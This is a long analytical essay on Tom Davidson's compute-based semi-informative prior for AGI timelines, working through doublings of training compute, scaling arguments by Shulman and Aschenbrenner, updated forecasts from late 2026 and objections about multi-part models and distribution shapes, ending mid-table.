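The calendar-year prior barely distinguishes the two periods, and the researcher-year prior slightly favours the first. Total researcher-years keep growing quickly for a while after hiring slows, because the large workforce of 2036 adds to the total every year. The compute record, by contrast, slows as soon as budgets stop rising, because it then grows only as fast as prices fall.

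The assumed fall in prices, 100-fold in sixteen years, happens to be one doubling every 2.4 years. This is exactly the rate at which the compute prior and the calendar-year prior agree in 2020. If the largest run had gone on costing $4.6 million, the compute prior would give 4.3% by 2036, and the calendar-year prior gives 4.2%. Nearly everything above that in the high scenario comes from bigger budgets. (The match is a coincidence of the central inputs. With a lower X, falling prices alone would already put the compute prior ahead.)

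The overall probability of AGI and its timing also depend on different inputs. With X at 1, the high scenario gives 22% for the first period and 6.3% for the second. With X at 10, it gives 8.1% and 2.5%. The evolutionary anchor, with its late start, gives 22% and 6.5%. The probabilities vary nearly threefold across these cases, but AGI is always 3.3 or 3.4 times as likely in the first period as in the second, which is close to the ratio of 21.1 doublings to 6.6. Someone who rejects Davidson's exchange rate between research and compute therefore has reason to change their overall probability of AGI, but little reason to change how much more likely they think it is before 2036 than just after.

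Forecasts of spending also determine the timing within each period. If budgets rise tenfold every two years, as they did between 2012 and 2018, they reach $100 billion in 2029, after about 18 doublings. The chance of AGI by that point is 11%. The seven years from then to 2036 add only 3 doublings, with a chance of 1.8%. If investors hesitate for a decade and then spend heavily, most of the probability falls in the 2030s. The total by 2036 is 12% in both cases. The split between the two decades therefore depends on budgets, which the prior doesn't predict.

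### Does this single out the present unfairly?

A forecast that favours the forecaster's own decade deserves some suspicion. Davidson himself doesn't think anyone in 1956 could reasonably have said that, if AGI came in the twenty-first century, it was particularly likely to come between two given years.

Under the compute prior, the isolated forecaster of 1956 spreads belief smoothly over the doublings without knowing when they will come quickly. The forecaster then learns from each annual update on inputs how many doublings have taken place. By 2020, the forecaster has a specific reason to treat the coming years differently from the 1980s, based on a fact about computers that someone could have checked without any opinion about AI.

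A weaker form of the objection seems harder to dismiss. If a forecaster counts trials in an input that surges, the years of the surge will look special. Someone who chooses compute after watching it take off has chosen the measure, out of the three, that makes the present stand out most. The 2020s look ordinary when trials are counted in calendar years and only mildly unusual when they are counted in researcher-years. Davidson's equal initial weights on the three priors reduce this problem but don't remove it, because compute made the list partly on evidence from recent AI research.

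### Most of the probability still lies later

In the high scenario with flat budgets after 2036, the chance of AGI is 12% by 2036 and 24% by 2100. Half of the probability up to 2100 therefore falls in the first sixteen of the eighty years, compared with less than a quarter under the calendar-year prior. This concentration does not mean that AGI will probably arrive in the 2020s or 2030s, because the scenario still leaves a 76% chance that it arrives after 2100 or never.

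The chance of AGI passes 50% only after 150 further doublings of compute, which would take until the 2340s at one doubling every 2.4 years after 2036. That date assumes the price of compute keeps halving at the same pace for three centuries, so it shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

Davidson's combined estimate rises from 8% by 2036 to 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35% for 2100. His curve flattens after 2036 because he assumes that the largest budget stays constant from then on and that the research workforce grows more slowly. He describes his forecasts of inputs after 2036 as crude.

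Epoch AI lists more points on the same curve, which gives AGI about a 6% chance of arriving before 2030 and an 11% chance before 2050. The probability therefore rises by about 0.7 percentage points a year in the 2020s, 0.25 points a year over the following two decades, and 0.18 points a year in the second half of the century. The curve reaches 10% in about 2044 and doesn't reach 50% this century. The 2020s get almost four times as much probability per year as the decades after 2050, but AGI still probably won't arrive in the 2020s.

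### Arguments from rapid scaling

Others make a similar argument without the formal model, usually with a much more confident conclusion. Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI who reviewed early drafts of Davidson's report, made the argument in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, using the same compute data as Sevilla and colleagues. He said that training compute had grown by more than twenty orders of magnitude since 1952, with a little more than half of that growth before 2010 and the rest at about four times the earlier pace. He concluded that the period had "a very elevated chance of AI per year" because developers were covering so much of the range of possible inputs each year.

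This describes the yearly chance in words, and his figures are close to the growth rates above. His claim about timing requires little beyond the compute prior.

Shulman then proposed a roughly uniform prior over orders of magnitude, with weight on 10^25, 10^30 and 10^35 operations. He thought it very unlikely that AGI would run on as little compute as the field had in its early days, which he compared to a fruit fly living for a minute. He also found it implausible that engineers would need as much compute as evolution used. In evolution, what each brain has learned is lost, only a little DNA passes to the next generation, and mutations that have already proved fatal keep recurring. Developers instead train networks by gradient descent, which calculates which way to adjust each connection, and they keep the results of each step.

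If the range of compute has an end-point, developers can cover a large share of what remains. Shulman estimated that the current scale-up would cover about half of the remaining orders of magnitude in roughly ten years. Someone with a uniform prior over those orders of magnitude should then put half of their probability on AGI arriving during the scale-up, assuming anyone ever builds AGI, which Shulman considered likely.

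The compute prior gives a far lower probability of AGI than a uniform prior does for the same growth in compute. If the record is 10^25 FLOP and the end-point is 10^35, half of the range is five orders of magnitude, or 16.6 doublings. A uniform prior gives a 50% chance that those doublings produce AGI, while the compute prior with the central inputs gives 10%.

If those 16.6 doublings fail to produce AGI, the compute prior lowers the chance for the next 16.6 to 9%, while the uniform prior raises it to 100%, because AGI must then lie in the half that remains. Davidson's own version of the uniform prior behaves similarly but less sharply, since it leaves 20% of the probability beyond the end-point. In the high scenario, it gives a 29% chance of AGI by 2036. The chance per order of magnitude of compute rises from about 4.5% in 2020 to about 6% in 2036, so the following sixteen years still get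 about 12%, even though they contain only two orders of magnitude. This curve is higher and less lopsided than the compute prior's.

Most of Shulman's confidence therefore depends on where the end-point lies. If it were the evolutionary anchor's 10^41 FLOP, half of the remaining range would be eight orders of magnitude, and even the high scenario covers only about six in sixteen years. Shulman's conclusion therefore requires large compute savings over evolution. He gives sensible reasons to expect them but doesn't estimate their size. He also cited the rapid progress of language models, which is evidence the isolated forecaster isn't allowed to use.

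Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known slogan in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening essay of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. An addendum to the essay is titled "Racing through the OOMs: It's this decade or bust", where OOMs are orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner writes that he used to distrust short timelines because it seemed a fallacy to think his own decade so special. He changed his mind when he decided that people should be uncertain about how many orders of magnitude AGI requires, not how many years.

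Aschenbrenner expects effective compute, which includes better algorithms, to grow by about five orders of magnitude in four years and by more than ten over the decade. Moore's law, the long-running trend of improving computer chips, delivered at best 1 to 1.5 per decade. He then gives three reasons why the pace can't last:

- Budgets will reach $100 billion or even $1 trillion by the end of the decade, close to the most that companies and economies can afford. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the economy, at around 2% a year.
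- Chips have improved unusually fast because designers have specialised them for AI and moved to less precise number formats. Designers can make most of these gains only once.
- Algorithms have improved as money and talent poured into the field. That inflow must slow when most of the suitable people already work on AI. He considers this the least certain of the three.

This account of the slowdown is fuller than Davidson's, in which only budgets level off while prices keep falling steadily. If Aschenbrenner is right about chips, the yearly chance of AGI will drop more sharply than in the high scenario.

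He concludes, more carefully than the slogan, that reasonable people can disagree about the median date, depending on how hard they think AGI is, but that the single most likely year should fall late in this decade or thereabouts. The compute prior mostly supports this, since the most likely year has to fall in a period of fast growth whatever the level. But if growth is fast and steady, the first year of that period is the most likely, because each failure lowers the chance of success on the next trial. To prefer the later years, a forecaster must either expect growth to speed up or know that current systems are not yet close.

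Ten orders of magnitude are about 33 doublings. Adding them to the 59 failures up to 2020, with M at 91, gives roughly an 18% chance of AGI this decade, which leaves more than 80% for the slogan's "bust". If growth then fell to the pace of Moore's law, the following decade would get only 2% or 3%. The 18% is probably too high, because a count of effective compute should also include earlier decades' algorithmic gains as failures.

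Aschenbrenner thinks AGI is much more likely than that, for a different reason. In the main part of his essay, he compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student, and argues that another jump of the same size would produce systems able to do the work of AI researchers by 2027. If this extrapolation from the models' abilities is sound, it justifies a high probability without any prior over orders of magnitude. Even if it is not, rapid scaling still makes AGI more likely in these years than in later ones, with roughly the modest probability that the compute prior gives.

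## What has happened to training compute and the estimate since 2020?

As of late 2026, the largest known training run is that of Grok 4, a language model xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is roughly 1,700 times what GPT-3 used, or 10.7 doublings in five years.

Davidson's scenarios for 2036 end at three levels of compute: the low one, the high one, and the $1 billion case behind his overall estimate. The table shows how much of the increase to each level remains.

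| End-point for 2036 | Compute | Doublings above GPT-3 | Doublings left after Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ($100 million) | 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 11.1 | 0.4 |
| Middle ($1 billion) | 6.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 14.4 | 3.7 |
| High ($100 billion) | 6.5 × 10^29 FLOP | 21.1 | 10.3 |

So training compute grew nearly as much in five years as the low scenario allowed in sixteen. Even at the high scenario's average pace, this growth would have taken eight years. A forecaster using the compute prior in 2020, and knowing that these 10.7 doublings were coming, would have put the chance that they produced AGI at 6.7%. They did not produce it, as the prior would lead us to expect.

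Nearly all of this growth came before March 2025. xAI's previous model, Grok 3, came out in February 2025 and used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, which made it the first model in Epoch's data above 10^26. Grok 4 used about an eighth of a doubling more than Grok 3, and Epoch knows of no larger run since, so the known record has barely moved for more than a year and a half.

### How firm is the figure?

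Epoch AI estimated Grok 3's compute from the training time, the available hardware, and public statements by xAI and Musk, and it rates the estimate as high-precision. The top grade in its model database means accurate to within a factor of three, or 1.6 doublings.

Estimates for most other companies are less reliable because those companies publish less. Where details are missing, Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method also overestimates the compute of any model with unusually good algorithms, since such a model scores higher for the same amount of training. Epoch declined to use it on Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for that reason.

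A developer may also have trained a larger model without disclosing it. One estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives about 10^27 operations as a reasonable figure for Anthropic's model Mythos, which would be one doubling above Grok 4. The estimate assumes 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for three months at 40% of full speed, which comes to 1.3 × 10^27 operations. However, these are operations on 8-bit numbers, which an H100 performs twice as fast as operations on more precise 16-bit numbers. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can therefore double the count on the same chips in the same time, without necessarily teaching the model twice as much.

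Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, tracks the five largest language models instead of the record alone. Their training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (the 90% range is four to six) and roughly 10,000-fold in total, which is 13.3 doublings. GPT-3 probably used far more compute than other language models in 2020, which would explain why the record has grown less than the compute of the top five.

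None of this changes the forecast much. With 13.3 new failures instead of 10.7, M + F is 163 instead of 160. Future doublings affect the forecast far more, and they depend on money and hardware.

### What the runs cost

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that the final training run cost $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, counting energy and hardware depreciation. By September 2025, the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Developers had passed the low scenario's $100 million about eleven years early.

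Compute has also become cheaper than Davidson assumed. At GPT-3's price per FLOP, Grok 4 would have cost $7.7 billion. If it cost $500 million, an illustrative figure, a dollar bought about 15 times as much compute as in 2020. Davidson assumed that the price of compute would fall 100-fold in sixteen years, which implies only a fourfold fall in five. Part of the difference probably comes from how the costs were counted, because GPT-4's figures already imply an eightfold improvement in compute per dollar over GPT-3 within three years, much faster than chips improve.

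Epoch's current growth rates are easier to compare with one another. Training costs rise 3.5 times a year and compute rises fivefold, so each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute as the year before. That fits Epoch's separate finding that AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. In doublings, the record group gains 2.3 a year, of which 1.8 come from larger budgets and 0.5 from cheaper compute. (Epoch's older sources have costs rising only 2.4 times a year, which would make the split more even.)

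### What could slow the growth, and when

The hardware for several more doublings already exists. Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Memphis and the largest known, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. In 100 days at 40% of full speed, using 16-bit numbers, it could complete a training run of about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the size of Grok 4's. But xAI was training seven models there at once in April 2026, two of them with 6 and 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. Colossus 2 also supplies computing power to Anthropic, under an agreement covering about 325,000 Nvidia chips. Musk had planned to release Grok 5 in early 2026, but it had still not appeared by 7 December.

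A new record may still come soon. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on LessWrong, guesses in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that a training run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That would add 1.6 doublings, which have a 1% chance of producing AGI under the compute prior.

**Chips.** The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year, its share of new chips must double every year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Taking over all the rest would give them only three to five times as much compute, a one-time gain of about two doublings. Luke Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*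 that the world's total stock of AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, faster than new sales. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will slow towards the same rate.

Developers have also trained for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as the practical maximum, and extending a run from 100 days to a year adds less than two doublings. The speed of the hardware used for frontier runs grows by a factor of only about 2.4 a year, so growth in total compute should slow to roughly that rate once runs stop getting longer.

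**Power and construction.** A data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build, so companies have already had to plan much of the capacity they will use in 2028. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, 1.3 doublings above Colossus 2. The high scenario ends far above this, with a run of 6.5 × 10^29 FLOP. Completing that run in 100 days would take about 190 million H100s. The Indiana data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic runs the equivalent of 700,000 H100s on 1.1 gigawatts. At that efficiency, the run would draw about 300 gigawatts, or about 80 if it were spread over a full year. Chips will become more efficient by 2036, but they would have to improve a great deal to make such a run practical.

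If the largest run costs $500 million at the end of 2026 and costs keep rising 3.5 times a year, a run will cost $100 billion by early 2031. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's total spending on compute is growing faster still, though OpenAI's is growing more slowly, at about threefold a year. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion at an annual rate, up from $433 million in 2023. Two more years of fourfold growth would take it to about $640 billion a year, which is hard to imagine for any single firm.

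Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text, will use only 11 times as much compute for a frontier model in 2031 as for one in 2028. That is 1.2 doublings a year, about half the current trend. Nesov also projects that the shortfall in training data will grow from fourfold for the 2028 model to fifteenfold for the 2031 model.

Epoch is more optimistic and thinks current trends can continue through 2030. If either view is right, the rapid growth probably ends between 2028 and the early 2030s, and the record then rises mostly at the rate compute gets cheaper.

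### The forecast from the end of 2026

With 10.7 more failures, F is 69 and M + F has risen from about 150 to 160. The chance that the next doubling produces AGI has fallen from 1/151 to 1/161, a drop of only about 7% after six years of some of the fastest growth in training compute on record.

The forecast for 2036 now depends on D, the number of compute doublings in the remaining ten years. Ten doublings would give 5.9%, fifteen 8.6% and twenty 11%. The table uses paths based on the figures above instead of these round numbers.

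| Path from the end of 2026 to the end of 2036 | D | Record in 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets stay flat, chips improve 49% a year per dollar | 5.8 | 3 × 10^28 FLOP | 3.5% |
| Davidson's high end-point | 10.3 | 6.5 × 10^29 FLOP | 6.1% |
| Nesov's rate for 2028 to 2031 throughout | 11.5 | 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP | 6.7% |
| Fivefold a year through 2030, then flat budgets | 12.7 | 3 × 10^30 FLOP | 7.4% |
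| In step with chip sales, 2.5 times a year | 13.2 | 5 × 10^30 FLOP | 7.6% |
| Fivefold a year throughout | 23.2 | 5 × 10^33 FLOP | 13% |

The last path is included as an upper bound. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year from $500 million, the largest run of 2036 would cost about $140 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. Budgets also seem unlikely to stay at today's level, given how quickly companies are buying chips. The paths in between all give 6% to 8%.

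In 2020 the high scenario gave a 12% chance of AGI by 2036. The new figure is lower, even though compute has since grown faster than that scenario assumed, because about half of the scenario's doublings have already happened without producing AGI. If we still expected the largest training run of 2036 to stop at Davidson's $1 billion end-point, the estimate would now be only 2.3%.

The other versions of the compute prior have also changed. The table uses the path with fivefold growth through 2030. The 2020 figures are Davidson's published averages of the low and high scenarios.

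| Version | Forecast from 2020 | Forecast from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion, X = 5 | 11% | 7.4% |
| Lifetime anchor | 12% | 8.9% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 18% | 13% |
| Even spread over orders of magnitude | 22% | 20% |
| Average | 15% | 12% |

Record training compute is now nine doublings past 10^24 FLOP, the level at which AGI had a 50% chance under the lifetime anchor. The estimate from spreading probability evenly across orders of magnitude has fallen least, because each order of magnitude passed without AGI leaves more probability on those that remain.

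All these figures assume that nobody has yet built AGI as Davidson defines it. If the best systems of late 2026 already meet that definition, the forecast no longer applies. If they don't, the model adds more failed trials, and a system just short of AGI counts the same as one far from it. Davidson deliberately excluded evidence about how close AI is to AGI, so the prior doesn't reflect any of the capabilities AI gained in 2025 and 2026.

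### Better models without record compute

The omission is harder to accept because many of the best new models did not set compute records. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations in training. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. According to backslashN's LessWrong thread, Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining.

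A model trained with 10^26 FLOP is 2.3 doublings short of Grok 4, so none of these Claude models counts as a trial. Nesov points out that "most" allows for larger runs, and he thinks Anthropic's strongest models probably used more. But he guesses that one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is still below the record.

The disclosure also casts some doubt on the compute trend. Epoch AI had extrapolated that trend to project around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. If Anthropic's frontier models mostly fall below that threshold, other companies' models may too, and outsiders may have attributed to compute some performance gains that came from better algorithms.

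OpenAI had already broken the pattern in 2025 with GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains that the company got more from improving its later stages of training than from a bigger final run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4, the record holder, was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than the smaller GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

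Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a new high of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the trend for earlier reasoning models. Yet from the release of Grok 3 to the end of 2026, the compute prior counts only an eighth of a doubling and gives AGI a chance of less than 0.1%, which seems implausibly low for those two years.

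One possible fix is to count all the compute that AI researchers use, which Davidson would have preferred to counting only the largest training run. The largest run's share of that total has probably fallen. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If research compute has grown as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, it has doubled about three times since Grok 3, and the chance of AGI in that period was closer to 2%. This is a rough estimate, because many of those chips are used to serve customers rather than for research.

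Kaplan discusses another candidate, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before any later training. Loss falls when developers improve their algorithms as well as when they add compute, so trials based on it would count some of the progress that the record misses. But it doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. The recent speed-up coincided with a growing emphasis on that stage.

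The problem could get worse. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to do more of the research into algorithms, so capabilities may improve faster even if training runs hardly grow. The compute prior would then give AGI almost no chance in the years when it was most likely. However, Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a better measure of compute might remain informative even if the size of the largest run does not.

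### How it compares with current forecasts

When Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, the most recent large survey of AI researchers was still the one with a median date of 2047. A survey conducted a year before that one had given a median of 2060 for the same milestone. The milestone is slightly more demanding than Davidson's AGI, because machines must outperform people at every task rather than just match them.

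The compute prior gives AGI a far lower chance of arriving by that date. Assuming fivefold growth through 2030, after which budgets stay flat and chip performance per dollar keeps improving 49% a year, the chance is 11% by the end of 2047 and 24% by 2100.

Sarma and colleagues also report that prediction markets and models based on compute trends give much earlier central estimates, in the 2030s, and that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years of early 2026. On the same growth path, the compute prior gives a 5.5% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and 8.3% by the end of 2039. So someone who thinks AGI is as likely as not by 2039 is relying mainly on evidence that the prior leaves out, such as what 2025 and 2026 models can do.

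## Is it reasonable to give every doubling the same chance?

The compute prior assumes that every doubling has the same unknown chance p of producing AGI. Each doubling that doesn't produce AGI lowers the forecaster's estimate of p, but in the model a doubling in 2020 is no more likely to succeed than one in 1960. Davidson accepts that this is unrealistic but argues that it doesn't make the forecast much worse.

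### Early doublings had no real chance

Edison's laboratory tested thousands of plant fibres as filaments for a light bulb. Any of them might have worked, so a fixed but unknown chance per fibre describes that search fairly well. The same assumption would describe the whole history of electric lighting badly, because for most of that history nobody had a steady source of current or a good vacuum pump. AGI may also need many advances in a particular order, in which case the first doublings could not have produced it.

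The prior takes those doublings seriously. About 30.5 doublings separate the $1 start from 10^15 FLOP, which is what a brain computes in one second on Joe Carlsmith's estimate. With the central median of 91 doublings, the chance of AGI by that point is

30.5 / (90.8 + 30.5) = 25%.

It is very hard to believe that the earliest doublings had the same chance of producing AGI as later ones. Starting the count later excludes those early doublings, but the chance then jumps from zero to its full value at the threshold. Davidson's other reply is to split AGI into parts.

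The parts might be abilities, such as vision, language, planning and social skills, or jobs, such as driving, teaching and consulting. Each part gets its own semi-informative prior with the same inputs, and AGI arrives when the last part is finished. The parts are independent, so quick success with one tells the forecaster nothing about the others. With one virtual success, a part with a median of m trials has an n/(m + n) chance of being complete after n trials. For k parts, the chance that all of them are complete is

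[n / (m + n)]^k.

If AGI requires more parts, each part must be easier for the overall difficulty to stay the same. Davidson keeps the difficulty the same by fixing the chance of AGI within the first 100 years of research, which is 25% for the calendar-year prior with a first-trial probability of 1/300. With two parts, each needs a 50% chance within 100 years, which gives each a first-trial probability of about 1/100. With ten parts, each has a first-trial probability of about 1/17.

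The two-part model gives AGI only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of arriving in its first year, compared with 1 in 300 in the simple model. The yearly chance then rises. It overtakes the simple model's in about 1990, peaks in the late 2020s and declines slowly after that. For 2036, given no AGI by 2020, the forecast is

[(80/180)² − (64/164)²] / [1 − (64/164)²] = 5.3%,

against 4.2% in the simple model. Davidson's own results are nearly the same:

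| First-trial probability in the simple model | One part | Two parts | 100 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 14% | 15% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

He also simulated a stricter version, in which researchers must complete the parts in order and can finish at most one per trial. With ten parts, the yearly chance stays low for longer and overtakes the simple model's after about fifty years. From then on, the two differ by no more than a factor of about 2.

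The objection by itself raises the forecast. If the early trials had almost no chance of success, their failure is weak evidence that AGI is hard. To get a lower forecast, a critic must also think that AGI is less likely in the first century than the simple model implies. Davidson describes an extreme version of this view, which starts from 1/1,000, assumes 100 parts, and holds fixed the chance over the first 500 years instead of the first 100. By the formula above, the forecast for 2036 then drops from 1.5% to about 0.1%, and the chance of AGI in the first century is below 0.5%. He thinks confidence in such a view would be unreasonable, but he gives it some weight by raising his probability that AGI is impossible.

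These results are for calendar years. The same formula also works for doublings. Here the median stays at 91 doublings while the number of parts changes:

| Number of parts | AGI by 10^15 FLOP, before any failures | AGI by 2036, high scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 12% |
| 2 | 20% | 14% |
| 10 | 14% | 16% |
| 100 | 13% | 17% |

The forecast for 2036 changes by less than half, which supports Davidson's claim that the simple model is good enough for that forecast. But even with 100 parts, AGI has a 13% chance of arriving on no more compute than a brain uses in one second. AGI can't arrive before its hardest part does, but the chance stays this high because the difficulty of that part is still very uncertain in the model. Anyone who finds the early chances absurd needs to start counting doublings later, whether or not they split AGI into parts.

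### What if we know that several parts are missing?

The models agree because the forecaster doesn't know how much work remains. In the two-part model in 2020, the forecaster knows that at least one part is unfinished, and the model gives a 56% chance that exactly one is and a 44% chance that both are. If one part is unfinished, the chance of finishing it by 2036 is 16/180, or 8.9%. If both are, the chance of finishing them is the square of that, 0.8%. The 5.3% forecast is the weighted average, and nearly all of it comes from the case where only one part is unfinished.

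Someone who knew that both parts were missing would therefore forecast 0.8%. Davidson gives a starker example using Laplace's rule, which is far too optimistic about AGI as a whole. He gives each missing part a first-trial probability of 1/2 and 64 failed years:

| Independent parts known to be missing in 2020 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
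| 5 | 0.03% | 8% |

If three parts are missing, a 20% chance falls to less than 1%. The longer-term forecast falls much less, because a century leaves time to finish all three.

Even if researchers had completed 997 of 1,000 parts, the model would still treat the last three as hard, because each has 64 failures of its own and the 997 successes don't count as evidence about it. Davidson uses this example to show how strong the independence assumption is. The assumption seems especially doubtful for compute, since a larger training run can improve many abilities at once. If the three missing parts were really one problem, the chance would go back up to 20%.

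For someone who is sure that AGI is at least a few years away, Davidson suggests the simpler correction of counting those years as failures in advance. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 lowers his overall estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

The reply therefore works for the isolated forecaster, who may not look at AI systems, but it doesn't help much against a critic who has looked at them and can name several unrelated things they cannot do. That critic has evidence the prior leaves out, and should make a lower forecast to the extent that the gaps are unrelated.

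### Is there such a thing as a first trial?

A more radical critic would reject the first step of the calculation. When the budget for the largest system rose from $1 to $1.01, nobody was making an attempt at AGI that could have succeeded or failed. On this view, a "first trial" has no sensible probability, and certainly not one that helps estimate the chance that a training run in 2020 would succeed.

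Davidson answers that the formula also describes a probability distribution over the amount of compute that AGI requires, so a forecaster can use it without believing that each doubling is a random trial. There may be a definite threshold, with every doubling below it certain to fail and the one that reaches it certain to succeed, but the forecaster doesn't know where it is. The chance that it lies more than x doublings above the start is still M/(M + x), so the forecasts stay the same.

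This reading meets the objection, because it drops the claim that every doubling has the same chance. It also makes the prior easier to criticise, since we can ask whether anyone would want to hold this distribution. With M at 91, it looks like this:

| Compute that AGI requires | Probability before any failures |
|---|---|
| Under 10^15 FLOP (one second of a brain) | 25% |
| 10^15 to 10^41 FLOP | 31% |
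| Over 10^41 FLOP (all of evolution), or AGI never arrives | 44% |

The middle row covers twenty-six orders of magnitude, including nearly every amount of compute that people seriously propose, but gets less than a third of the probability. The failures up to 2020 rule out the first row and part of the second, which leaves a 72% chance that AGI requires more compute than evolution used. Someone who takes the estimate of evolution's compute seriously would probably find this much too high.

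In the trial version, the shape of the distribution follows from an unknown constant p and a beta distribution over its possible values. This reading drops the trials, so it also leaves the choice of this family of distributions "unmotivated", as Davidson concedes. He argues that the shape hardly matters, because the forecast depends mainly on how hard AGI seemed at the outset, how much the failures count, and how fast the inputs will grow. He expects that changing the distribution while keeping those three fixed would change the probability for 2036 by less than a factor of 2. He says this argument isn't watertight, and he lists about a dozen other distributions that he didn't work through, including the log-normal and the gamma.

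The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser reviewed the report jointly, and the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joe Halpern each wrote a review. Davidson discusses the trial assumption at greater length in his reply to Hájek and Strasser. In notes to the version on the Open Philanthropy website, he also lists reference classes that reviewers proposed for the first-trial probability. They include ancient ambitions such as immortality and teleportation, hard business problems, and the gap between the first idea of a technology and its realisation, as with computers from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing. He isn't sure what probabilities these would give.

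Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, contrasts ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions and conclusions at the start, with papers whose readers must hunt for key assumptions throughout. The factor of 2 is an example of why this matters. Davidson says in his executive summary that a different framework would not significantly change the results. But his comparison with the multi-part models assumes a fixed chance of AGI in the first 100 years. He states this condition much later, and dropping it can change the forecast more than tenfold.

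A distribution over required compute should also depend on what the compute is for. Beating chess grandmasters presumably takes less compute than AGI, and superintelligence may take more. Davidson grants that his method responds to such differences only roughly. A large change in the goal would change which past technologies seem relevant, but a small one might not change any of his judgements. He thinks the method can at least distinguish AGI from the philosopher's stone, for which he would use a lower first-trial probability, a much earlier start and a higher initial weight on impossibility.

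### Should the chance rise as compute grows?

Suppose someone thinks that 10^41 FLOP would very probably be enough for AGI. As record compute approaches that level without success, they should give each new doubling a higher chance of producing AGI than the last, whereas the compute prior gives it a lower one.

The chance of success at the next doubling, given that all earlier ones have failed, can fall, stay constant or rise.

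**It falls in the compute prior**, because the forecaster is unsure of p and treats each failure as evidence that p is small.

The chance of success per trial stays constant under a geometric distribution, which the prior approaches as the number of virtual successes goes to infinity. The forecaster is then certain of that chance and learns nothing from failure. Davidson rejects this distribution because even 10,000 years of failed effort would not lower the chance for the following year. If each calendar year is a trial and the first has a 1/300 chance of success, the choice makes little difference. The probability of AGI by 2036 is 5.2% with a constant chance and 4.2% with one that falls after each failure. If the first-trial chance is 1/100, the difference is much larger, with probabilities of 15% and 8.9%.

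The chance of AGI per doubling rises under a log-uniform distribution, which one of the four versions of Davidson's compute estimate uses. Every order of magnitude of compute between a start-point and an end-point starts with the same probability. When one passes without AGI, its probability moves to those that remain.

With 20% kept for amounts above 10^41 FLOP, the other 80% covers the twenty orders of magnitude from 10^21, so each gets 4%. GPT-3 had already passed about two and a half of them, which removes roughly 10% of the probability and raises the share of each remaining one to about 4.5%. The low scenario for 2036 covers another 3.3 orders of magnitude and the high scenario another 6.3:

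3.3 × 4.5% = 15% and 6.3 × 4.5% = 28%.

(Davidson prints the second figure as 29% in his main text and 28% in a note.)

For a fair comparison, all three shapes start at 10^21 FLOP and put 80% of their probability below 10^41 FLOP. The table shows the chance that the next tenfold increase in compute produces AGI, followed by the forecasts for 2036 as of 2020.

| | Falling | Constant | Rising |
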